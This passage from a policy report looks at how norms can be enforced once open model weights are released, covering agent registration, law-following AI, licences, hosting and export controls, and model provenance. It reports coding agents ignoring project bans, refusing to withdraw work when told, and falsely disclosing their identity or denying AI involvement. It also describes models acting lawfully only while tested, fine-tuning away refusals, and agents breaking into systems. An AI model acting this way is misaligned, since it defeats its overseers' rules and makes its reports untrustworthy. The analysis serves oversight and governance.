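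The draft doesn't mention open weights, but it counts a person who runs an agent purely for their own use as a provider, so a hobbyist with a downloaded model would have to register just as a company would. The FTC could let providers self-certify when they register, and would then have 180 days to evaluate them. It could remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agent broke the rules. The government's standards institute would have to find or write technical standards for verifiable delegation. These would let a platform confirm an agent's identity, the validity of its registration and what its user has allowed it to do. Users could withdraw that permission at any time.

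The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from the Office of Senator Mark Warner says that only registered agents would be able to access platforms, which should keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones. The bill itself is less strict, because it says only that a platform "may revoke or deny access" if an agent's provider has not registered. Hadfield would instead penalise platforms that fail to check. Large platforms often want to keep other companies' agents out, so many would probably use this power. But a platform that found unregistered agents profitable could apparently let them in.

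People who deal with an agent can also learn little from its registration about how it will treat them. Most of the duties in the bill protect the user, requiring the agent to keep data safe, follow instructions and not profit at the user's expense. The U.S. Senate draft asks a working group of government agencies to address harm to businesses from fraud or mistakes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and it then went to the Senate's commerce committee.

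### Designing agents to obey the law

A government could also try to build the duty to register into the agent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes work should refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their owners tell them to. Models can already read and reason about statutes, so developers would not have to translate each law into code. If the law required agents to register before trading, an unregistered law-following agent would decline to trade.

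The proposal is strongest for governments, which are hard to sue and might otherwise staff their offices with agents that carry out any order. For private agents, O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how much the law should require in advance. They come close to addressing open weights when they consider making it an offence to knowingly possess an agent that doesn't follow the law, and suggest that possessing an agent could mean possessing its model's weights. Such an offence could apply to people who downloaded altered models, but it would be very hard to police, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that strictly limiting possession of powerful agents could create its own risks.

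Critics have mostly raised difficulties other than open weights. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports worries that automatic obedience would enforce laws more rigidly than legislators intended, and that treating agents as having legal duties would distract from their developers' responsibility. It does not discuss open weights.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side would work. Spain and Britain already regulate certain funds that are not legal persons but have their own assets and can face legal action, and agents could have a similar status. It is less certain that developers can make agents keep obeying the law, since a model may learn to behave lawfully when it detects a test and act differently afterwards. Hernandez Delgado's remedies include monitoring agents after release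 and reviewing their approval after any significant retraining. Both are feasible for a closed service, but with open weights, the only person who knows about the retraining may be the one who did it to stop the model from obeying the law.

### How unaltered agents treated project rules

Even agents that nobody has tampered with can be poor at obeying rules that tell them to stop. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, using volunteer software projects, many of which now have written rules about AI. Some of these rules ban contributions made with AI, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain tests or leave particular steps to a human.

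The researchers asked four agents to fix 106 reported bugs from 49 software projects. Three agents used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fourth used the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The agents worked on private copies of the projects, which contained the rules, but the request did not mention the rules. If an agent broke a rule, the researchers told it which one and gave it one chance to correct the violation. The table shows the range across the four agents.

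| What the rule required | Obeyed without help | Obeyed after one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Don't contribute | 0% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | 0–33% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 55–97% |
| Run the required tests | 4–92% | 90–100% |

Ignorance explains much of the first column, since the agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of the 347 runs in which the software hadn't already loaded it. It doesn't explain the second column, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, probably the strongest of the models, kept its contribution in all 30 cases after the researchers told it that the project banned AI work and asked it to withdraw. When the researchers instead put the text of the ban in a file that agents read at the start, three of the four still never refused.

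The samples are small, especially for steps reserved for humans, where each agent had only nine or ten usable runs. A project's house rule also has less authority than a statute, and a developer could presumably train agents to take such rules more seriously. But a duty not to act without registration is a similar rule, because it requires an agent to abandon a task its user wants done. Without help, all four agents ignored every ban, including the three with closed weights. After a correction, the open-weight agent withdrew its work in 4 of 27 cases, compared with 7 of 30 for Anthropic's model and at most 2 of 30 for each of OpenAI's two.

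Some of the disclosures were also false. Agents running on DeepSeek and on GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. What an agent discloses about itself is therefore not very reliable. Yang and colleagues recommend that the software running the agent fill in its identity automatically, and that projects enforce bans from outside the agent, for instance by requiring human review or using a program that blocks the contribution.

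### An unregistered agent places an order

A trader could download open weights, fine-tune the model never to refuse an instruction, and run an unregistered agent on it. The agent could then find a manufacturer of bicycle helmets and offer to sign a contract for 5,000 of them, with payment due 60 days after delivery.

Suppose first that the only safeguard is a rule trained into the original model against signing anything unless it is registered. The trader's fine-tuning may already have removed the rule. If not, the trader can train the model on a few dozen examples of agents signing contracts, or have the surrounding software feed it a message saying that its registration is in order. The model cannot verify that message independently because all its input comes through that software. Either way, the manufacturer receives a polite and competent order and cannot tell that the model ever had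 such a rule.

Suppose the law requires the manufacturer to check an agent's registration. Its ordering system requires a credential, which is a statement signed by the registry that contains the name of a responsible company, the agent's spending limit and a public key. The system then sends the agent a random number to sign. Only somebody with the matching private key can sign it correctly, so a credential copied from another agent is useless without its key. Finally, the system checks with the registry that the registration is still valid. The trader's agent has no credential, and fine-tuning can't produce one because the registry's signing key was never in the weights, so the manufacturer declines the order.

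The trader could register, and the altered model would then pass the check. The credential shows who answers for the agent but not how it will behave. That may be enough for the manufacturer, which mainly wants to be paid and to be able to sue someone if it isn't. A registry could demand more, such as the credentials O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, which also certify how well an agent scores on tests of obeying the law. But unless somebody inspected the machine, the trader could have one model tested and then run another.

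The check also depends on the manufacturer's willingness to lose a sale. A seller who gives 60 days' credit has good reason to ask who is buying, but one who is paid in advance may not care, so Hadfield wants penalties for sellers who fail to check. As another incentive, O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting a person cancel a bad contract that a lawless agent talked them into. The manufacturer could then get out of the deal, but would not recover helmets already shipped to a trader who has disappeared.

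### Where no check takes place

A registry cannot reach private use, because a second party has to check the credential. Someone who uses an altered model at home to write malware shows no credential to anyone, and neither does an intelligence agency that analyses phone records with local models. Agents that break into a system also avoid the check. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through flaws in its systems. Warner cited that attack when introducing the bill, but a registry can only stop agents that request access from someone who checks credentials.

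Many sellers will have no duty to check their customers' registration. Warner's bill covers only very large platforms, so it would not apply to the helmet manufacturer unless the manufacturer sold through one of them. A national law will rarely bind a supplier abroad, and criminals who sell stolen data will not check registration. Cloud providers, download sites and payment companies could run their own checks, but only where their services are used.

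A more ordinary way around the rule is to borrow a user's credentials. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that take over a browser in which the user has already logged in, or reuse the cookies that identify a returning customer. Because the account is already known to the website, the site may not detect that software is operating it. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that Warner's bill does not deal with such agents, because it is written on the assumption that agents will use a separate means of access. If the account belongs to the trader, the harm is limited, because the manufacturer still has a real person to sue. If the account is stolen, the registry does not help, but it would not help against a human thief either.

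An agent can also pose as a person without using an account. Pattison and colleagues report that agents can now avoid the patterns of mouse movement and scrolling that gave earlier bots away, and that each new barrier is soon bypassed. Admitting to being an AI can also get an agent banned. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. When volunteers challenged it, it admitted to being an AI, and Wikipedia banned it.

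Warner's bill would change that incentive on large platforms by giving registered agents a right of entry that disguised ones lack. That should persuade most honest operators to register. The trader who never meant to pay for the helmets would have less reason to register, and could tell the agent to say it is a person. To stop that, the manufacturer would have to ask its human customers for proof of identity too.

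## Can licences and use policies bind people who download a model?

A user who accepts a model's licence promises to follow its terms. Such promises appeal to developers of open-weight models because a user who trains away the model's refusals still has a legal duty to comply. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote Meta assuring the US government that the use policy for its Llama 2 model prohibited specific high-risk uses. In practice, a developer can seldom enforce such a promise against a stranger, though it has a better chance against an established company.

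For a norm to apply beyond the people who first download a model, the licence has to say what users may not do, require them to pass the same terms on to anyone who gets the model from them, and end their permission if they break those terms.

### What the licences require

Apache 2.0, the most common licence among popular open-weight models, was released in 2004 for ordinary software. It does not forbid any use. Section 2 lets everyone use, change and share the work, and section 4 sets conditions for sharing it, such as including the licence text and keeping copyright notices. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such a broad grant leaves no room for a separate policy restricting use.

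A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, includes a list of forbidden uses. The one published with the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation", among other things. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the people who receive it. The licence also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer can't do this when the model runs on a computer it has no access to.

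Meta's Llama licence incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that bans military use, espionage and weapons development. It also forbids users to present Llama's output as human-made, which would cover the imaginary chatbot Anna. People who redistribute the model must include a copy of the agreement. If they break it, Meta may terminate their licence, and they must then delete the model. Other terms protect Meta's business. Services with more than 700 million users need a separate licence, and Llama 2 users could not use the model to improve rival language models, a restriction Meta dropped in Llama 3.1.

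A developer that wants such restrictions has to give up the label "open source", because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to discriminate against any field of use. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama fails the definition partly for this reason.

Most developers don't attempt to restrict use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 85% stated a licence but only 21.2% referred to a use policy, and 61.4% had permissive licences. Alibaba publishes a usage policy on its website for its Qwen models, which made up almost a fifth of the sample, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in their documentation. A user could reasonably rely on the licence and never learn of the policy.

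Where a use policy exists, it may be the only barrier to the uses it restricts. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave the medical, legal and financial advice that their developers' terms restricted.

### Does anyone own the weights?

A developer that goes to court needs a legal right to rely on, which for software is copyright. A user who breaks a condition of the licence loses permission to copy the program, and copying without permission is infringement. An American appeals court enforced an open-source licence on this basis in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2024 case in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL, another open-source licence.

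Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify for copyright. American copyright law requires human authorship, and although people choose the training data and methods, software sets the weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are. Courts do protect object code, which people can't easily read either, but Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote the weights.

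They are also pessimistic about copyright in the training data. Developers mostly don't own the texts they collect, and taking everything available on the internet involves little creative selection. Copyright probably protects the program that runs the model, but users can switch to a different program.

Their argument is persuasive for American law, though Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent. European developers may have another option. The EU gives database makers a right that rewards investment and doesn't depend on authorship, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could arguably cover model weights.

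Even if copyright protected model weights, it might not be enough to enforce every licence term. American courts treat a breach of a licence as infringement only if the broken term is closely tied to the rights that copyright grants, such as copying and distribution. A duty to keep a notice on copies meets this test more easily than a ban on military use, which a court might treat as an ordinary contractual promise.

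A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page, but other people often upload copies of open-weight models with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms. American courts also disagree about whether a contract can restrict the copying of something that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce a narrow ban on harmful uses than a ban on training competing models.

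### Licence terms that get lost

Jewitt and colleagues measured how often models come with their licence text and copyright notice. They traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it to an application on the software site GitHub. Of the 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications, 74.2% had both.

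Applications rarely kept the models' copyright notices either. Jewitt and colleagues found 2,104 cases in which an application used a model with complete paperwork, and the application kept the notice in only 121 (5.75%). They attribute much of the problem to the design of the two sites. GitHub projects usually have a separate licence file, while people who upload to Hugging Face tend only to name the licence in the model's description.

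These figures probably overstate how many users don't know the terms, since anyone who sees the label "MIT" can find the text online. The audit also covers only models that can be traced to their training data, and developers declare that data for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. It didn't test whether people pass on the restrictions in RAILs or the Llama licence. But keeping a notice takes almost no effort, so if developers drop it this often, there is little reason to expect them to take more care with a long list of forbidden uses.

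Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who use models without the required paperwork may be infringing copyright. For the weights themselves, this is true only if copyright protects them. If it doesn't, the missing paperwork harms the developer more than the user, because the developer loses its best evidence that the user knew the terms.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known alleged breach of an open-weight licence involves ChatBIT, a version of Llama adapted for military intelligence work, which six Chinese researchers described in June 2024. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. According to the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), they fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records and hoped to explore its use in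 command decisions. A Meta director told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

It is unclear which terms applied. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but give its release date as February 2023, when Meta introduced the original Llama. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) is similarly ambiguous. The original Llama had different terms, which allowed research and non-commercial use. Meta would have had to establish which version the researchers used, where they got it and what, if anything, they had agreed to.

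A developer also has to find out about a breach. ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper. Cheung found other papers in which employees of Chinese state arms companies used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming and to simulate battles. Laboratories or criminals that published nothing would probably have escaped notice.

Enforcement also requires a defendant whom a court has power over. Here the researchers had given their names and employers, which is more than a developer usually learns about people who download a model. But an American court has little power over a Chinese military academy, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the army to stop using a model because an American company objects.

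Finally, a developer needs a remedy worth the cost of a lawsuit. Meta could terminate the researchers' licence and demand that they delete the model, but it couldn't check whether they had done so. Contract damages normally compensate for losses, and Meta would struggle to show a financial loss from one more use of a model it gave away. Meta had already sent copyright takedown notices in March 2023 about unofficial copies of the original Llama, but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms.

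Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers". Meta played down the breach, and a spokesperson quoted in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* called the role of a single "outdated" model irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. Meta was probably right that ChatBIT mattered little militarily. One of Meta's research leaders told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean", and Chinese companies have since published much stronger models of their own. But the licence would have been no more effective against a more harmful breach.

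Three days after Reuters published its report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). It later extended the offer to allied governments (Meta, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). A company can waive its own licence terms, so the ban in effect prohibited military use only without Meta's permission. An American defence contractor had good reason to wait for that permission, but the Chinese researchers could use the model without it.

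### Public enforcement without a licence

A public authority can act against the same conduct without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Because the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, the city didn't have to prove that anyone owned the weights or that the defendants had accepted a developer's terms. It still had to identify the people behind the websites and bring them before a court.

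Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach and want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They worry that companies could use private terms to suppress competition or criticism. The image company Midjourney, for example, once threatened in its terms to "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers were testing at the time whether image models reproduced copyrighted work, and Midjourney removed the threat after they objected.

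Chae and colleagues would rather improve the licences. They have drafted a revision of Apache 2.0 for AI models that attaches the use policy and covers legal rights besides copyright. This would remove the contradiction in Qwen's terms and make clear to users what they may not do. It wouldn't create a right in the weights where the law provides none, or help a developer find out what happens on a private computer. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical. They also want people to acknowledge safety information before downloading, and users and hosting sites to act against misuse.

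### Companies with something to lose

Licences are more likely to work with established companies. For example, Moonshot requires larger service businesses to sign a separate agreement for Kimi K3. A business that sells access to the model has to advertise it, so Moonshot can easily notice. The business also has an address and assets, and payment is an obvious remedy for Moonshot to seek. Moonshot's legal right might still be doubtful, but many companies would rather sign than pay lawyers to test it.

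The same pressures can support a norm about conduct. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on Llama will probably have a lawyer read the licence, and it has little to gain from telling customers that the chatbot is human. Its customers may also demand proof that it follows the terms of the software it uses.

This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much licences change companies' behaviour, and the audit by Jewitt and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Only seven of 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Large companies evidently neglect licence paperwork too, although leaving out a file is very different from knowingly breaking a ban on weapons development.

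Licences may protect developers more reliably than they protect the public. Nobel and colleagues observe that open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. Developers who have given up control of a model can also argue that they did not cause the harm others do with it.

A licence could still create legal risk for Anna's owner, who runs a business. If the owner had accepted Meta's terms and built Anna on Llama, Meta could find the app, identify the company and threaten to sue. But an owner who reads the terms first can choose DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, whose MIT licence doesn't require anyone to disclose that Anna is a machine.

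## Who else can enforce a norm once the weights are out?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor or stop the people who use them, but most of those people depend on other companies. They download the model from a website, rent computers to run it, sell what they build through an app store and take payment by card. Each of these companies is a control point, a party outside the model through which someone can enforce a norm. A control point can refuse to deal with the model or the person running it, whether or not the model's training is still intact.

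| Control point | What it can see | What it can block | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts | Downloads from its own site | Other sites, file sharing, renamed copies |
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Who pays, and how much computing they use | Access to its machines | False names, foreign clouds, their own hardware |
| Company that runs the model as a service | The prompts and answers as well | Single requests or whole accounts | Another provider, or a private copy |
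| App store or payment company | The product and its seller | Sales through its own system | Ordinary websites, other ways to pay |
| Business user | Suppliers' declarations, its own tests | Its own purchases and use | Suppliers that hide a model's origin |
| Government purchaser | The same, often with a right to audit | Sales to agencies and their contractors | Selling only to private customers |

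### Download sites and the image models

A download site can take down a file quickly once it has identified it. From January, California will forbid such sites to knowingly offer generators that don't mark their output. But finding the files is hard. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 113,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Uploaders name and describe their own models, and the site would have to run a model to learn how it behaves. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the US Commerce Department could require these sites to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. Scanning might catch familiar backdoors but would miss new ones.

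Image models are the hardest test so far of these sites' ability to enforce norms, because offenders use altered versions to make child sexual abuse material. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-made images in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. People can make these images offline on their own computers, where no company sees them.

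In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 included more than 1,000 confirmed images of abuse. It recommended that sites stop distributing models based on that version unless the models had added safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then people had made many copies and modified versions, and a copy remained on the site under another account.

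Sexual images of adults made without their consent followed a similar course. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, mostly from the site Civitai. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues cite that report as an example of large sites struggling to find and remove models that break their own rules.

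Pressure from payment companies is the most encouraging part of this history because it changed the policy of Civitai, the site that hosted most of the models. It worked because Civitai was a business that needed to accept cards. People who re-uploaded the files for free had no income to lose. App stores can also enforce rules, but only on the apps they distribute. A store could require companion apps to disclose that they are machines and remove the hypothetical chatbot Anna for failing to do so, but Anna's owner could move it to an ordinary website. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps also works mainly against sellers.

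Each takedown still makes a model harder to find, but it does little to help the victims of these images if a determined classmate can find another copy with ten more minutes of searching.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

A company that runs an open-weight model as a service can monitor its customers much as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only rents out machines knows much less. It knows each customer's name, payment method and how many processors they use, but it doesn't normally inspect what customers store or compute, and customers can encrypt much of it. It therefore has difficulty distinguishing a customer who generates abuse images from one who generates harmless pictures.

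A cloud company will almost certainly notice someone training a leading model, because the job occupies thousands of processors for weeks. Altering a finished model or running a small one takes far less computing, so it is harder to spot. A cloud company is therefore better placed to ask who is building the next large model than to find out what somebody does with an existing one.

### How much of the problem these companies could solve

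MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a government could enforce a ban on a dangerous open-weight model through the companies that distribute and host it. Anyone who wants such a model has to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of them. A ban would push the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users. Governments already forbid guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, even though they know some people will break the law.

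This is persuasive for the largest models, because few people own the machines to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and they need to be in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of that memory, which is too little. Most companies that want to use Kimi K3 will rent the hardware or buy the model as a service, and they will stop using it if their provider tells them it is illegal.

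Smaller models need less hardware. At the same compression, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash needs about 276 gigabytes, which a small firm could afford, and a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7, which fits on a gaming computer. Sokhansanj found that altered models of that size can be as compliant as much larger ones. They know less and make more mistakes, but that hardly matters for a chatbot like Anna, which only has to make conversation. Small models also keep improving, so a ban that depends on people having to rent hardware will probably cover a given ability for only a limited time.

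A ban on hosting would not affect the copies people already have, which they can keep and pass on without a cloud company. Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Meta's original Llama spread in 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which users send each other pieces of a file and no central site holds it.

MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach hosts, companies and customers abroad, and calls this the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China, which already works with American police against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He also wants the United States to require both open and closed models to meet its safety rules as a condition of access to its market. Cooperation could work for a few dangers that both governments fear, such as help with biological weapons. It is much less likely to work for rules on political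 speech or on chatbots that pass for human, where the two governments may disagree.

The comparison with guns also has a limit. A gun ban that most people obey will prevent many shootings, and a similar ban on a model would prevent many careless uses. But the ban may not stop the one capable group that wants to attack a power grid, which is also the group most likely to have saved a copy of the model.

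### Export controls and published weights

Export controls suit weights that a developer keeps private, because officials can approve or refuse a transfer abroad. Once anyone in the world can download the weights, there is no particular transfer to license. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026), Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and concludes that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints".

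The American government made the same distinction in its January 2025 rule on AI diffusion, which set conditions for exporting advanced chips and models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to any country. The rule did not control open-weight models. A developer therefore needed a licence to send such weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. Officials judged at the time that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks.

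BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also used cloud companies as a control point before any weights existed. A cloud company helping to train a controlled model for a customer based outside a list of approved countries was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the company should apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. This had little effect. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

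Governments can also restrict access to chips before a model is published. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, for instance in overseas data centres. If the rule works, it could delay or weaken the successors to Kimi K3, but it can't affect Kimi K3 itself.

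The government could go further and require a licence to publish weights. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. The First Amendment may also be an obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they do.

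An American licence also couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing in China. Another article in Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. The Chinese government is better placed to prevent Chinese releases, and it has considered doing so. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reported talks in July 2026 between regulators and companies including Alibaba and Zhipu about possible limits on sending weights overseas. A formal proposal for new export controls followed in October. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Even if it did, models already published would stay in circulation.

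### Governments and companies as customers

A government can refuse to buy a model even when it can't stop the model from circulating. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* notes that the order, which became public in October, also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. The order doesn't apply to the military or the intelligence agencies, and TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* points out that it doesn't stop private individuals from downloading DeepSeek's models.

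The department's main reasons concerned DeepSeek's own service, which stores users' data in China. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own computers would not send its prompts to DeepSeek. The department also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful content. That is a better reason to exclude a local copy, but it would also apply to many models from other countries.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China want to go much further. On 20 November their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen compare the models to the Chinese network equipment that American phone companies bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect the models to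 be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

The lawmakers' recommendations to the government rely heavily on its power as a customer. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds a proposed bar on using federal cybersecurity grants to pay for such models. A ban would need further action before it bound anyone.

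The investigation may already have had some effect. The coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint. But Cursor also had another reason to switch, because SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, bought it in August. Still, a company that has or wants government customers could plausibly change its suppliers before the law required it to.

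Companies also run their own checks. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash, another company in the investigation, told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats and validates model files with cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after its publisher released it, but not that the publisher's version was safe. Senator Tom Cotton wants to bar government contractors from using Chinese models. In a letter reported in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, he argued that such models may contain backdoors and that auditing gives only limited assurance.

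A purchasing ban applies to businesses that want to sell to the government. A contractor that makes a false declaration risks losing the contract and paying heavy damages. The ban also gives other companies a reason to ask their own suppliers which models they use, as a duty to check registration would. But it depends on a model's origin rather than its behavior, so it would allow an American model with its refusals trained away and exclude an unaltered Chinese model that behaved perfectly.

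A purchasing ban also misses many of the people who cause the most concern. The chairmen cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An attacker like that has no federal contract to lose, and neither does Anna's owner, who sells only to lonely people.

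Price also works against the ban. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and in August about 60% of the American traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren considers the chairmen's proposal for an American open-weight programme their best idea, because companies will keep choosing Chinese models as long as they lack a good domestic alternative.

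### Telling which model a product was built on

Most of these measures depend on knowing which model a product uses, and sellers don't always disclose that. When Cursor's maker released Composer 2 in March 2026, it compared the model to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. It disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). A bill-of-materials requirement would have made the company disclose this earlier, but a purchaser would still have had to trust the disclosure.

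Provenance methods are meant to check such answers. A developer can put an identifying mark in the weights before publishing them, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, or by adding a faint pattern of noise to the weights. This mark identifies the model, whereas the watermarks that lawmakers have asked for identify its output. Casper and colleagues find that such marks can be hard to make both durable and unnoticeable, and that distillation or a combination of changes to the model can defeat some of the sturdier ones.

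Another method compares the models' weights directly and doesn't require a mark. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so the weights of two models trained separately resemble each other no more than would be expected by chance. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so an altered copy still closely resembles its parent. A statistical test can measure the resemblance and estimate how likely it would be if the models were unrelated. Researchers have also used the weights alone to reconstruct family trees of models.

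Casper and colleagues say that comparing two particular models takes little work, whereas charting every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A purchaser checking whether a product contains a banned model needs far fewer, because it can compare the product with a short list of well-known originals. A download site could do the same to find renamed copies of a model it had removed. Ordinary fingerprints can't do this, because they match only unaltered files.

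The comparison can fail in several ways. A merged model has more than one parent, but current methods mostly assume only one. A model distilled from another model's answers may share none of its weights. Someone may also disguise a model, and few methods are designed to handle that. Most tests also require access to the weights, so a customer who uses a product like Composer 2 over the internet can't run them. Researchers have begun to develop tests that use only a model's answers, but a government would want to know how often these tests are wrong before it cancelled a contract because of one.

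A supplier could instead prove how it trained a model. In principle, cryptography would let it show that it had left out certain data or applied a particular kind of safety training, without revealing the data. For models with billions of parameters, this still takes too much computing to be practical. Developers have shown little public interest in any of these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance in the technical reports for the most popular open-weight language models, or in those for image and video models often used to make deepfakes.

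Knowing where a model came from is most useful when someone already has a rule about its origin, such as a purchasing ban or a licence that requires payment, and has the power to enforce it. A test might show that Anna runs on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but that model's licence allows this use. The people who talk to Anna would learn more from being told that they are talking to a machine.

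## What have lawmakers asked of open models?

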